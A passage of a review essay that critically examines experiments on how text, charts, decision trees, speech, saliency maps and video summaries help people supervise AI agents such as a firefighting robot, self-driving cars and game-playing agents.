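The groups also differed before anyone had seen the robot. Thirteen of the 20 people who got text had a bachelor's degree, compared with one of the 20 who got the bar chart. The text group also scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting technology in general, with a mean of 4.08 against 3.80. People who readily trust technology will probably trust a firefighting robot more, whichever form of explanation it gives. Pietroianu acknowledges both differences and considered a regression to estimate their influence, but ran out of time.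 Pietroianu also did not assign people to the groups at random, but collected the bar chart data first and the text data afterwards.

Even a reliable difference in interventions would not show that text led to better supervision. Pietroianu takes the extra interventions with text as a sign of engagement and healthy scepticism. That is possible, but intervening helps only if the robot has given the decision to the wrong party, and the thesis does not assess whether it had. It also does not measure how long people took over each decision, though speed is the most plausible advantage of a chart.

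The experiment weakly suggests that text explanations made some people think the robot was more competent, which might be useful if the robot is that competent. It provides very little evidence for the more ambitious half of the paper's conclusion, that text improves supervision.

### Other theses with the same bar chart

Pietroianu mentions that the bar chart data were also intended for other studies. Other Delft students used the same chart as their baseline in June 2024, each with 20 people in the baseline group and 20 in a new group. They seem to have shared the baseline participants too.

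Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, kept the chart and added a contrastive explanation, which gives the changes that would have led the robot to the opposite allocation. The program looks for these by changing values and recalculating the sensitivity. In the example with a score of 3.97 and a limit of 3.5, any one of three changes would have let the robot keep the decision: ten more minutes before collapse (3.47), a victim close to the fire source (3.49) or a temperature below the threshold (2.06). Supervisors are liable to get this information wrong when they read it off the bars.

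Capacity trust was 5.82 with the addition and 5.38 without it, which Wu reports as a significant increase (p = 0.029). But Wu tested only for an increase. The reported means and deviations give an interval of about −0.02 to 0.90 for the difference, so an ordinary two-sided test would narrowly miss significance. Satisfaction fell from 3.89 without the addition to 3.59 with it. Wu again tested only for an increase, which gave a p-value of 0.97, whereas a two-sided test would have given about 0.06. A supervisor could plausibly find the extra information helpful and still dislike having more to read, but the data are too limited to tell.

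Wu's participants also intervened less often when they got the contrastive explanation (in 1.6 percent of allocations, compared with 6 percent, p = 0.092), and Wu suggests that they may have understood the robot better. Pietroianu, however, saw more interventions as a good sign. The number of interventions cannot show whether an explanation works if both an increase and a decrease count as success.

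The baseline groups in these theses are almost certainly the same 20 people. Wu's baseline group has the same mean moral trust, satisfaction, risk propensity and general trust in technology as Pietroianu's bar chart group, and its mean capacity trust differs by 0.01. Pandeva's baseline group has exactly the same number of people at every level of gaming experience.

This affects the comparison of bars and text. If those 20 people happened to give low ratings, any new group would have looked better by comparison. The people who saw Wu's addition also saw the bar chart, and they trusted the robot almost as much as Pietroianu's text group did, which is hard to explain if bars reduce trust. General distrust of technology cannot explain the baseline group's lower ratings in Wu's comparison, because that group scored higher on the questionnaire about trust in technology (3.80) than Wu's new participants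 did (3.55). But two groups of 20 people can still differ in many ways that questionnaires don't measure.

Pandeva gave participants a written general rule in place of the baseline's chart. According to one such rule, shown with a message that hands over a rescue decision, the sensitivity is above the robot's limit "in 30.77% of cases" when the temperature is high and the distance is large. A supervisor who reads this closely learns that the robot usually keeps such decisions, even though it is handing this one over. The rule leaves out the time to collapse, which determines whether the robot hands over such a decision. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly from the baseline. Because both the form and the content of the explanation changed, no result could have settled which form is better.

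In the on-demand study, Negrilă (2024) changed only the timing of the chart. The on-demand group had to press a button labelled "Extra info" to see it. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who asked for the chart more often did not trust the robot noticeably more or less. Negrilă suggests in the poster that the charts may have overloaded participants with information. The chart may also not have mattered much to them, since they were about as satisfied when it was hidden.

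None of these null results rules out a moderate effect. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.7, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 points on the trust scale. The gap between bars and text is smaller than that.

### The same look with different content

Verhagen and colleagues had a larger sample (72 people in three groups) and a better design. They registered their hypotheses in advance, balanced the groups on education and general trust in technology, and had each participant supervise both robots in a varied order. One group's messages gave the predicted sensitivity alone, another's added the feature contributions, and the third's added the possible consequences in a similar-looking display.

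The main outcome was the share of the robot's allocations that a participant left unchanged. The researchers ranked these shares from lowest to highest across all participants and both robots. Participants who saw consequences had a mean rank of 59, compared with 78 for those who saw feature contributions and 80 for those who saw no addition. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two.

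The type of explanation was weakly associated with what people did, with a Cramér's V (a measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.086. The p-value, below 0.0001, makes this association look more certain than it is, because the test treats about 1,900 decisions as independent when only 72 people made them. The comparison of ranks mostly avoids this problem because it uses one figure per person and robot.

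The pattern of the interventions is more persuasive than their number. With the more autonomous robot, people who saw the possible consequences for victims and firefighters took back a growing share of decisions as the sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the share stayed flat in the other groups. All three groups could read the sensitivity score in the message, and one could see what contributed to it, but only the group that saw consequences responded to the score. Even so, people across the three groups took back on average only 27 percent of the decisions that the more autonomous robot should have left to them under the 4.2 cutoff.

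The researchers think that showing consequences reminds people of their responsibility. In interviews with 22 of the participants, one who had seen consequences said they took a decision back because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Five people in that group gave control or responsibility as a reason, but so did four who had seen feature contributions, so the interviews don't really explain why the two groups behaved differently. They may have differed because consequences bear on the supervisor's choice, while feature contributions only explain a number.

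The type of explanation had no detectable effect on capacity trust (p = 0.25) or moral trust (p = 0.26). The researchers had expected people who saw consequences to trust the more autonomous robot less, but they did not find this either. These results are another reason to be cautious about Pietroianu's result on trust. Adding a new kind of information is a bigger change than replacing bars with written numbers, yet it had no measurable effect on trust in a larger and better balanced experiment.

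Explanations also didn't affect *meaningful human control*, a combined measure of whether the supervisor is in charge and able to take responsibility. The researchers scored five things from 0 to 1: how well participants felt they could exercise control, their awareness of the situation, their understanding of the robot, whether they intervened correctly, and their sense of moral responsibility. They used the lowest of the five as the final score, on the reasoning that a supervisor who fails in one respect isn't in control. This makes the measure insensitive, because an explanation could improve four of the scores without changing the result.

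The weakest score varied with the type of explanation. Incorrect interventions were the weakest score in 16 percent of cases with no addition, 10 percent with feature contributions and 4 percent with consequences. Difficulty in exercising control, which includes time pressure and losing the overview, was the weakest in 24 percent of cases with consequences and in 16 to 17 percent otherwise. People who saw consequences may therefore have intervened better but felt more stretched. Overall, understanding of the robot was most often the weakest score, in 39 percent of cases.

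Pietroianu compared two ways of presenting feature contributions, which made no detectable difference to behaviour when Verhagen and colleagues tested them, so one would expect the form to matter little. However, Verhagen and colleagues presented the contributions only as a picture. The picture may have been the obstacle, and people might have acted on the same contributions in a sentence. Pietroianu's 22 interventions against 16 are compatible with that idea but far too weak to support it. A proper test would present contributions and consequences each in both forms and assign supervisors at random. Verhagen points out that the simulation can compare textual, visual and hybrid explanations, and it already has questions that test understanding and a standard for correct interventions.

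### Text in a simulated pandemic

Supervisors have less patience with text when several things are happening at once. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) put seven health care professionals in that position. Four had volunteered in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, and three worked in hospitals. In a simulated pandemic, they had to assign each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds for everyone, and patients got worse while they waited.

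Each round had 16 patients. After a round without help, the professionals worked with an agent that advised them, then with one that divided the patients between itself and them, and finally with one that made all the decisions while they watched. The agents gave written explanations, such as which facts about the patient had mattered or why one option was better than another.

The professionals rarely used the explanations. In the round with advice, one complained that "all that text took too much time to read" and suggested a visual form. The suggestion came up again in the next round, when two people left patients with the agent without reviewing its reasons because it would have taken too long. In the final round, one of them said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Everyone felt they learned more in that round from watching the agent's decisions than from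 reading about them.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested only text, so the professionals were asking for a form of explanation they had not seen. Their complaints are good evidence that the text was too slow for this task. We can only guess whether a chart would have been quick enough, and reading one would still have required them to look away from the waiting patients. The conflict with Pietroianu's result is also smaller than it seems, because Pietroianu measured trust and satisfaction after a task in which the robot invited people to take their time, while the triage professionals were describing what they could manage while the queue of patients grew. Even the triage professionals considered the explanations useful in hindsight.

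Besides lacking time, the professionals skipped the explanations because they took the agent's advice to represent what doctors in general would decide. Many changed their minds when it disagreed with them. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said, and another saw no need to consult the explanations for much the same reason. The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts. The text about the patient's features did not correct the professionals' mistake, and a chart of those features would not have either. A short note about where the advice came from might have corrected it, if they had read it.

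## A self-driving car explained by sentences, highlighted images or decision trees

Pietroianu counted how often people overruled the firefighting robot, but did not measure whether they were right to. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2024) could check this because they built an agent whose advice was wrong about 30 percent of the time. People used the advice to direct a simulated self-driving car, and the agent explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree.

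The simulated city has a seven-by-seven grid of streets, some of them blocked by construction sites and crashes. The car steers and brakes itself, but at each intersection it waits for a person to choose left, right or straight ahead. The person sees the view from the car, a small map showing the car's position and the destination, and a pop-up with the agent's suggestion and explanation. A wrong turn leads to a roadblock or a much longer route. After a roadblock, the car returns to the same intersection and the person chooses again.

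The agent calculates the shortest open route, so it always has the correct answer. To give bad advice, the program recommends the opposite turn. If the best choice is straight ahead, which has no opposite, the program removes the left or right turn and recommends the other. The briefing covered these rules, so anyone who recognised bad advice also knew which way to go. Silva and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of bad suggestions that people accepted.

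The researchers made all the explanations by hand so that the flaws of any one explanation method would not affect the comparison. The results therefore apply to tidy examples of each form. For instance, the highlighted images resemble saliency maps, but a saliency map calculated from a real model may be much harder to read.

### How to read a decision tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The reader starts at the top, answers the question there, follows the matching branch to the next question, and stops on reaching an action. A small invented tree for highway driving might look like this:

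```
Is there a slower car close ahead?
├── No  → keep lane and speed
└── Yes → Is the left lane free?
          ├── Yes → move left
          └── No  → Is the right lane free?
                    ├── Yes → move right
                    └── No  → slow down
```

The decision tree reaches "move right" through three answers: there is a slower car ahead, the left lane is occupied and the right lane is free. It also shows that the car would have moved left if the left lane had been free, regardless of the right lane. The sentence "I moved right because there was a slower car ahead" is true, but a supervisor would not learn from it that the car prefers the left lane.

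A complete decision tree roughly doubles in size with each added level of questions. With three levels, it has seven questions and eight outcomes; with ten, it has 1,023 questions and 1,024 outcomes. A reader needs to answer only ten questions to reach an outcome in the larger tree, but the whole tree would not fit legibly on a screen.

The decision trees in the city experiment were small, and the path to the suggested turn was highlighted. Blue marked true answers and red marked false ones. A person could therefore follow the highlighted path and ignore the rest of the tree, without working out any answers.

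### Thirty people, three forms

In the first study, 30 people with an average age of 24 completed two practice routes and then nine timed ones, three with each form of explanation. Silva and colleagues rotated the forms and balanced their order across participants.

People preferred sentences to images, and images to trees. They also accepted bad advice less often with sentences than with images (p = 0.002), but the researchers report no significant difference between sentences and trees. Trees took the longest to read.

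Silva and colleagues counted how often one mistake directly followed another, relative to each person's total, and found that this happened significantly less with trees than with sentences (p = 0.001) or images (p < 0.001). They suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. That seems plausible, since people can learn a tree's fixed layout, while a new sentence may have little connection to the previous one. But people also spent longer on each decision with a tree, and the extra time may have helped by itself.

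People's preferences were a poor guide to their performance. Those who liked images best, for example, did not do best with images.

Participants had to finish each route quickly, but the clock stopped while they made up their minds at an intersection, so the extra time they took to read decision trees didn't count against them. That delay would matter more in traffic, or when people see a decision tree during a live game.

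### Bad weather, bad advice

Participants could recognise bad advice by a *red herring*, an irrelevant feature in the explanation. They learned in the briefing that the agent was malfunctioning whenever it considered external factors such as the weather, the radio or rush-hour traffic. Construction sites, crashes and the shortest route were legitimate reasons. One explanation with a red herring was "I think we should turn right because clear skies could impair our cameras."

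In an image, the red herring was a highlighted sky. In a decision tree, it was a question on the highlighted path about something like the weather. The same question elsewhere in the tree didn't matter, so people had to check each question's position as well as its content.

This cue may favour sentences. The briefing gave the rule in words, so a person reading a sentence could look for the words they had just heard, while a person viewing an image had to notice a coloured sky among coloured buildings, trees and road. A good sentence also named a legitimate reason, such as construction on the road to the right, whereas a good image might contain no recognisable reason. The experiment therefore compared explanations that differed in content as well as form.

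The first study also used only six different sentences, and a few participants said they found it easier to memorise the correct explanations than to apply the rule. For their second study, Silva and colleagues used 47 sentences and made the trees and images more complicated. A pilot with 12 people found no significant change in the pattern of results, though a sample that small could easily have missed one.

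On the other hand, people had only one warning sign to learn for images and half a dozen for sentences. That should have made images easier to check, but people still accepted more bad advice with images.

The cue is artificial because participants had to treat rush-hour traffic, a sensible reason to avoid a road, as a symptom of a fault. A real navigation system with an outdated map would recommend a blocked road because it was "the shortest path to the goal", which counted as a trustworthy reason in this experiment. The over-reliance results therefore show how well people apply a known rule to each form of explanation. That is useful if the supervisor knows how the agent tends to fail, but otherwise an explanation may contain no warning sign.

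Some people recognised that a suggestion was wrong but accepted it anyway, because the destination lay in that direction and they hoped the road would be open. Changing the form of the explanation is unlikely to prevent this.

### Choosing the form for each person

Since people's preferences and performance did not match, Silva and colleagues built a system that takes account of both when it chooses an explanation. After each intersection, the person says whether they would like to see that form again, and the system records whether they took the best turn. From these records it calculates two sets of probabilities for showing a sentence, an image or a tree. One set, d_P, favours the forms the person likes, and the other, d_T, favours those with which they make fewer mistakes. The system then mixes them:

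d_B = λ·d_P + (1 − λ)·d_T

The weight λ (lambda) depends on the person's likely next turn, which a neural network predicts from the positions of the car, the destination and the nearest roadblock. The network is trained on earlier participants and adjusted to the present one. λ is the probability the network gives the predicted turn if that turn is the best one, and 1 minus that probability if it is wrong. The system is meant to indulge people when they are likely to be right and help them when they are likely to be wrong.

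Suppose someone has seen each form ten times. They made one mistake with sentences, four with images and two with trees, and they said no to seeing the form again twice for sentences, once for images and six times for trees. For each form, the system multiplies the number of bad outcomes by the ratio of all outcomes to good ones. For mistakes with images this gives 4 × 10/6 = 6.67. It divides the result by the number of forms with at least one bad outcome (three here) and makes it negative, which gives −2.22. A standard function called softmax then turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1, with higher scores getting larger shares:

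| | Sentence | Image | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only (d_P) | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Performance only (d_T) | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| Mixed, 90% sure of the best turn (λ = 0.9) | 40% | 56% | 4% |
| Mixed, 90% sure of a wrong turn (λ = 0.1) | 54% | 14% | 32% |

This person likes images but makes mistakes with them. They will probably get an image when they seem to know the way, and a sentence or a decision tree when they seem about to make a mistake.

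When the network is unsure, the rule can do the opposite of what its designers intended. With three possible turns, the most likely one may have a probability of only 40 percent. If that turn is the best one, λ is 0.4, but if it is wrong, λ is 0.6. The system then gives more weight to preferences when it expects a mistake.

In the second study, 60 people each tried the mixed system and one alternative, with three routes for each. The comparison with performance-only selection had 24 people, and the other three had 12 each:

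| Alternative to the mixed system | Over-reliance | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Lower with the mixed system (p = 0.018) | Shorter routes with the mixed system (p = 0.038), but people more often asked to see the form again with preferences only (p = 0.020) |
| Random choice | Lower with the mixed system (p = 0.033) | People felt the mixed system suited their preferences better (p = 0.036) |
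| Performance only | No significant difference (p = 0.15) | No significant differences |
| Always sentences | No significant difference (p = 0.87) | No significant differences |

People accepted more bad advice when they got the form of explanation they asked for than when they used the mixed system. Their ratings of how well each system suited their preferences did not differ significantly, and they rated performance-only selection well even though it ignored those preferences. Silva and colleagues conclude that people cared more about reaching the destination than about getting the explanation they liked, which seems right for this task.

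The conclusion is stronger than the statistics justify. The researchers ran 20 tests across the four comparisons, and none reached the p-value of 0.0025 that a Bonferroni correction would require. They estimate that they would have needed more than 240 participants to detect all the effects they were looking for. Twelve people are far too few to establish that the mixed system is as good as always using sentences.

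Even if the mixed system is as good as sentences alone, a designer who already knows that sentences work best could just use them. Silva and colleagues see the mixed system as a way to avoid a large study for each new task. But it needs information about the best turn at every intersection to count mistakes and set λ, and an agent with that information could recommend the best turn itself. The method makes more sense during training, when an instructor knows the answers and wants to find out which form of explanation suits each supervisor.

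### Predicting a car on the highway

A supervisor who wants to know what an agent will do in general needs more than one reason at a time. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, explained the entire policy of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The policy was a complete decision tree with three levels of questions. They presented it in four ways:

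- the tree itself
- a paragraph that a template produced from the tree
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

All four explanations come from the same source and describe the same policy, so their content is much more closely matched than in the city experiment. The decision tree is the policy itself, not an approximation of it, so all the explanations are faithful.

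The experiment ran online with 231 people, each of whom saw one form of explanation. They first watched a one-minute video of the car, which ended in a crash for some and at a finish line for others. Then they watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next few actions, choosing from five options such as "move right and speed up". They also rated their confidence. Then they answered the same four questions, this time with the explanation.

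Besides counting correct answers, Tambwekar and Gombolay calculated a score weighted by confidence. Each answer is worth between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the participant's confidence, and wrong answers count as negative. The score is the total with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, a participant who first answers four questions with a confidence of 0.6 each, getting two right and two wrong, has a total of 0. If they then get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, their new total is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, and their score is 2.0 − 0 = 2.0.

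People given the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people given the modified text, and 1.1 more than people given the basic text. The standard errors give 95 percent intervals of roughly 0.5 to 2.0 and 0.4 to 1.8, so the advantage is probably real but could be modest. Both the tree and the program beat the modified text on the confidence-weighted score, by 2.5 and 1.4 points respectively.

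Larkin and Simon would predict this. If a text describes each of the eight outcomes separately, with its three conditions, the reader may have to go through 24 conditions to find the right case, while on the tree they answer three questions. But the program is also text, and it too did better than the modified text, so the explicit branching may have helped more than the graphics. Indentation alone was evidently not enough, because the modified text was also indented.

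The modified text was nevertheless the most popular. People rated it as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001). Tambwekar and Gombolay report no significant difference in ease of use between the tree and either text, and only the program was clearly harder to use. Their conclusion that people found text more usable than trees is therefore a little too broad. The form of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

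The more experience people had with computer science, the worse the texts did relative to the tree and the program, both for prediction and for several of the ratings. People with little experience did relatively better with the modified text. Tambwekar and Gombolay report this as a regression coefficient, so it is unclear whether novices predicted better with text than with a tree or whether the tree's advantage was just smaller for them. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, about 11 or 12 for each form, so the pattern needs a larger test. One participant called the program "functionally useless", as someone who has never read code might find it.

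Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference, so designers should be wary of choosing the form of explanation by asking supervisors which they are. The opening crash worsened people's attitude to the agent but did not affect their predictions.

The tasks differed between the city, where sentences did well, and the highway, where a decision tree did. In the city, people had to judge one reason for one turn, and a short sentence was enough. On the highway, they had to work out a series of actions from a set of rules. Together, the experiments suggest giving the supervisor a sentence for each decision and a tree to study beforehand, though neither tested that combination. The experiments are also not fully independent, since Tambwekar and Gombolay are among Silva's co-authors. The highway experiment put people under little pressure, because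 they could rewatch the opening video as often as they liked and never had to take over the car.

### What passengers hear and read

Designers of real automated cars often choose between showing explanations on a display and speaking them aloud. Most experiments on this choice treat people as passengers with no duty to supervise. They measure whether an explanation makes the ride more pleasant, not whether it prepares someone to act.

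In *Enhancing passenger-vehicle interaction through multimodal explanation for unexpected behaviors*, Hong, Kim and Lee (2025) tested written and spoken explanations with 70 people in a driving simulator. The car behaved unexpectedly in eight situations, involving, for example, the weather or traffic. Each group of passengers got text, speech, both or neither, and half of the groups also had another task to do during the ride. Text or speech alone improved the experience compared with no explanation, and speech improved it more.

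Combining text and speech helped only passengers without another task. For busy passengers, it was worse than no explanation. A likely reason, based on Wickens's theory, is that text and speech compete with each other for attention, which the other task also needs. The exact pattern is uncertain because each of the eight groups had only about nine people, but the result is a good reason not to assume that two forms of explanation are better than one.

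Other experiments found benefits from adding media. In *Communicating Minimal Risk Maneuvers to Passengers*, people experienced emergency manoeuvres with text, with text and audio, or with text, audio and a human avatar. Trust and enjoyment rose as media were added. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *What's Happening*, combined a map, text and a voice assistant and reported that average trust rose by over 8 percent. Neither result shows how well speech would work alone.

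In a Delft master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti compared voice and text directly by having 36 people ride in a virtual car. Trust was higher with voice, but the difference was not significant. Some rides included buttons for intervening. Avgousti assumed a car that needs no human help, and so treated interventions as something to reduce. With Silva and colleagues' faulty agent, a display that discouraged people from intervening would have been harmful.

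Speech can also be a nuisance. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a virtual car while they watched the road or used a phone. One version of the car spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. When both versions spoke about an event, they used the same recording. People found the selective version more appropriate and much less disruptive, and trusted both about equally. So the timing of speech may explain part of its apparent effect in other experiments.

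Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed 35 people, 12 of them with visual impairments, videos of the same ride with three amounts of spoken information. Trust rose when the car announced its manoeuvres and route changes in addition to safety warnings, but adding information about sights and the destination brought little further benefit.

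Experiments on real roads are rarer. *What and When to Explain?* tested explanations with passengers under real driving conditions, but it compared different kinds of graphics and timings, so it does not show whether words would have worked better.

### Taking over the wheel

A driver in a conditionally automated car may look away from the road but has to take control when alerted, so an explanation has to help within seconds. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) compared an explanatory display with a basic one in a simulator with 64 drivers. The explanations did not significantly reduce the time drivers needed to take control in either planned or unplanned takeovers. The experiment varied whether the display gave explanations, not the medium it used, so a particular medium could still help.

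Colley and colleagues mention two more specific earlier findings. Nadri and colleagues found that adding sound to graphics gave people better situation awareness than graphics alone. Glatz and colleagues found spoken words better for urgent information and non-verbal sounds better for context. Both findings support using sound for a driver who may be looking at a phone, but neither shows that hearing the car's reasons leads to a faster or safer takeover. A 12-word spoken reason takes about four seconds at an ordinary reading pace, so a driver with little time may be better off hearing the instruction first and the reason afterwards.

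## Game-playing agents explained by maps, charts and video

Most experiments with game-playing agents let people study an explanation for minutes, while a driver may have only seconds to use one. Games are still useful for testing explanations because researchers can show everyone the same decisions and ask what the agent will do next. Game-playing agents' policies are also harder to present than the highway car's, which was a tree with eight outcomes, because they are usually neural networks that nobody can read directly.

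### What an action is worth

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. For each situation s and action a, it learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to come, with later rewards counting for less. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent this way to play a game in which a tank attacks forts. After each move, the program adjusted the estimate:

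new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × Q of the next action)

The learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. If the old estimate is 50, the reward is 21 and the next action is worth 70, the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (21 + 0.9 × 70) = 53.4. After 30,000 practice games, the agent took whichever action had the highest value.

Those values came from neural networks with more than four million adjustable numbers. A supervisor who sees that one action is worth 90 and another 65 can tell which one the agent will take, but not why.

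*Reward decomposition* splits each value into types of reward. The tank gained points for harming enemies and lost points when its own side suffered, and a separate network learned the value of each of six reward types. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the two types for towns and cities:

| Expected points from | Attack the big fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +45 | +30 |
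| Destroying enemy forts | +80 | +105 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −15 | −30 |
| Destruction of friendly forts | −20 | −40 |
| Total | 90 | 65 |

A chart shows each number as a bar. The agent attacks the big fort, even though the small one would bring more points from enemies (135 against 125), because it expects its own side's losses to be half as large. The bars faithfully explain the choice because the agent chooses by their sum.

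They can also expose a fault that a supervisor could not detect from the totals. While learning, the real agent sometimes moved at random and hit friendly forts. It stopped making random moves after training, but its values still included the damage and so predicted losses that were not going to happen. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's paranoia.

Saliency maps show which parts of the screen affected a value. Silva and colleagues drew their highlighted road images by hand, but a real saliency map must be calculated. For the tank game, the program changed one object at a time and reran the network. It might turn a friendly fort into an enemy one, shrink a big fort, remove a tank, or change an object's health by 30 percent. The more the value changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map.

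If changing a fort from friend to enemy moves one bar from −15 to −3, the change is 12, so the fort lights up on the map. It would be just as bright if the bar had moved to −27, because the calculation ignores the direction of the change. The map can therefore show that the fort's side matters, but not whether the fort makes the attack more or less attractive.

### Bars, maps, or both

Anderson and colleagues tested both graphics on 124 students, none of whom had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the tank would attack before they saw its choice and the explanation, so each explanation could help only with later predictions. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

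At the end, participants described how the agent worked. For full marks, they had to say that it acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. People who had seen both graphics scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Neither graphic alone produced a significant gain. With the groups pooled, people who had seen bars scored higher than people who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

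The descriptions also differed in what they mentioned. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight who noticed the paranoia had also seen the bars. Ten of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction had seen the maps.

Anderson and colleagues take this last result as a distinct strength of saliency maps, but it could easily be luck. About half of all participants saw maps, so at least ten of those 15 people would be in the map groups by chance about 15 percent of the time. All eight people who noticed the paranoia were in the bar groups, which would happen by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time, though the researchers picked this theme out of 18 because the groups differed on it. Even so, only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars found the fault, and they had minutes to look for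 it.

Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three decisions, the group with both graphics was the least accurate and the group with no explanation was the most accurate. At one of these, the tank attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with no explanation predicted that the tank would attack this enemy because its health was lowest. A participant with both graphics considered the tank's own health, then which objects were enemies, then which enemies were healthiest, and chose the wrong target.

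The bars helped most when the agent's priorities were unusual. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when one was threatening a friendly city. Most people expected it to defend the city, but those who had seen the bars predicted its actions better at all three decisions involving an enemy tank. The chart had no bar for destroying tanks because none of the six reward types was for that. A complete chart can show that the agent has no reason to do something, much as the drawing of Larkin and Simon's pulleys shows there is no second rope.

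People who saw bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007). Those who saw both graphics felt more rushed than one would expect from adding the effects of each (p = 0.015). If people feel rushed with eight minutes per decision, a supervisor with only seconds to decide could hardly use the full display.

No group read a textual explanation. The experiment compares two kinds of graphics with different content, so it cannot show whether the numbers in the bars would have worked as well in sentences.

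Saliency maps had also done poorly in an earlier experiment with the video game Pacman. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that people predicted the agent's moves equally well from maps and from plain screenshots, though their guesses differed in some situations. In one, 60 percent of the people with maps expected Pacman to continue down, while 75 percent of the people with screenshots expected it to go left, nearly all of them because of a cherry there. Without an explanation, people often assume that the agent has the same goals they would have.

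### Choosing which moments to show

Bars and saliency maps explain one decision at a time. To convey a whole policy, a program can select short excerpts from a long recording of the agent at work. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, did this for Pacman with an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It rates the importance of each situation as

I(s) = highest Q − second-highest Q

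A situation whose three best actions are worth 80, 30 and 25 has an importance of 50, because any action other than the best would be much worse. With values of 80, 78 and 25, the importance is only 2. The program picks situations in order of importance, skipping any that look too similar to one it has already chosen, until it has five. It then adds the ten steps before and after each one. With the published settings, each excerpt lasts about three seconds, so the whole summary takes under 20 seconds.

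An earlier version of the algorithm subtracted the lowest value instead of the second-highest. Huber and colleagues changed this because Pacman has nine possible actions, some of which the agents had hardly tried, so the lowest value could be meaningless.

Importance depends on the agent's own estimates, which is a serious limitation for a supervisor. If the agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, it will value all its options there about equally. The summary will then probably leave that situation out, so the supervisor may not notice what the agent has failed to learn.

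Huber and colleagues recruited 133 people online and showed them video summaries of three Pacman agents. One agent had learned from the ordinary score, one only from eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Some participants saw important moments, and others saw randomly chosen ones, mostly of routine play. Half of each group also saw green saliency maps over the video. Participants named the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

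| | Random moments | Random moments with maps | Important moments | Important moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming key objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen (of 3 pairs) | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The choice of moments mattered most. Important moments significantly improved the score for naming objects, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). They also helped people choose the better agent, but this effect was significant only without maps (p = 0.014).

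Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve any measure. The result closest to significance was for choosing the better agent, among people who had seen random moments (p = 0.062). Among people who had seen important moments, written descriptions of strategy scored somewhat higher with maps than without (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088). The maps may have made people who had seen random moments worse at naming objects, since their score fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement in this score and report a p-value of 0.965. A two-sided test would have given about 0.07.

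The maps helped so little partly because most people seem not to have used them. On average, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers in the first task mentioned the green highlighting. It moved with the video, which made it hard to follow, and one participant said it was too small to be very useful.

Some people in pilot tests also misread the highlighting. They thought an agent was good because the highlighting covered many areas, which suggested that it was considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned which information was important. The 19 participants with advanced experience of AI seemed to benefit more from the maps when comparing agents, but this is weak evidence because each group had only four or five of them.

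To test whether the maps reflect what the agent has learned, Huber and colleagues also replaced parts of the network with random numbers, which should change the maps. The maps did change, but too little when the random numbers replaced the final layers, which turn what is on the screen into a value for each action. A map explaining why Pacman went left could therefore look much like one explaining why it might have gone right.

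### When the text is longer than the picture

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, compared graphics directly with text, and the graphics won easily. Their system, PolicyExplainer, fits a decision tree that agrees with the agent's policy in at least 99 percent of situations. A user can ask three kinds of question:

- *Why did the agent do this?* The system follows the tree to the action and draws the conditions along the way as a coloured line.
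- *Why not do that instead?* It finds the most similar situation in which the agent would have taken the other action, and draws both sets of conditions.
- *When does the agent do this?* It draws the three sets of conditions that cover the most situations.

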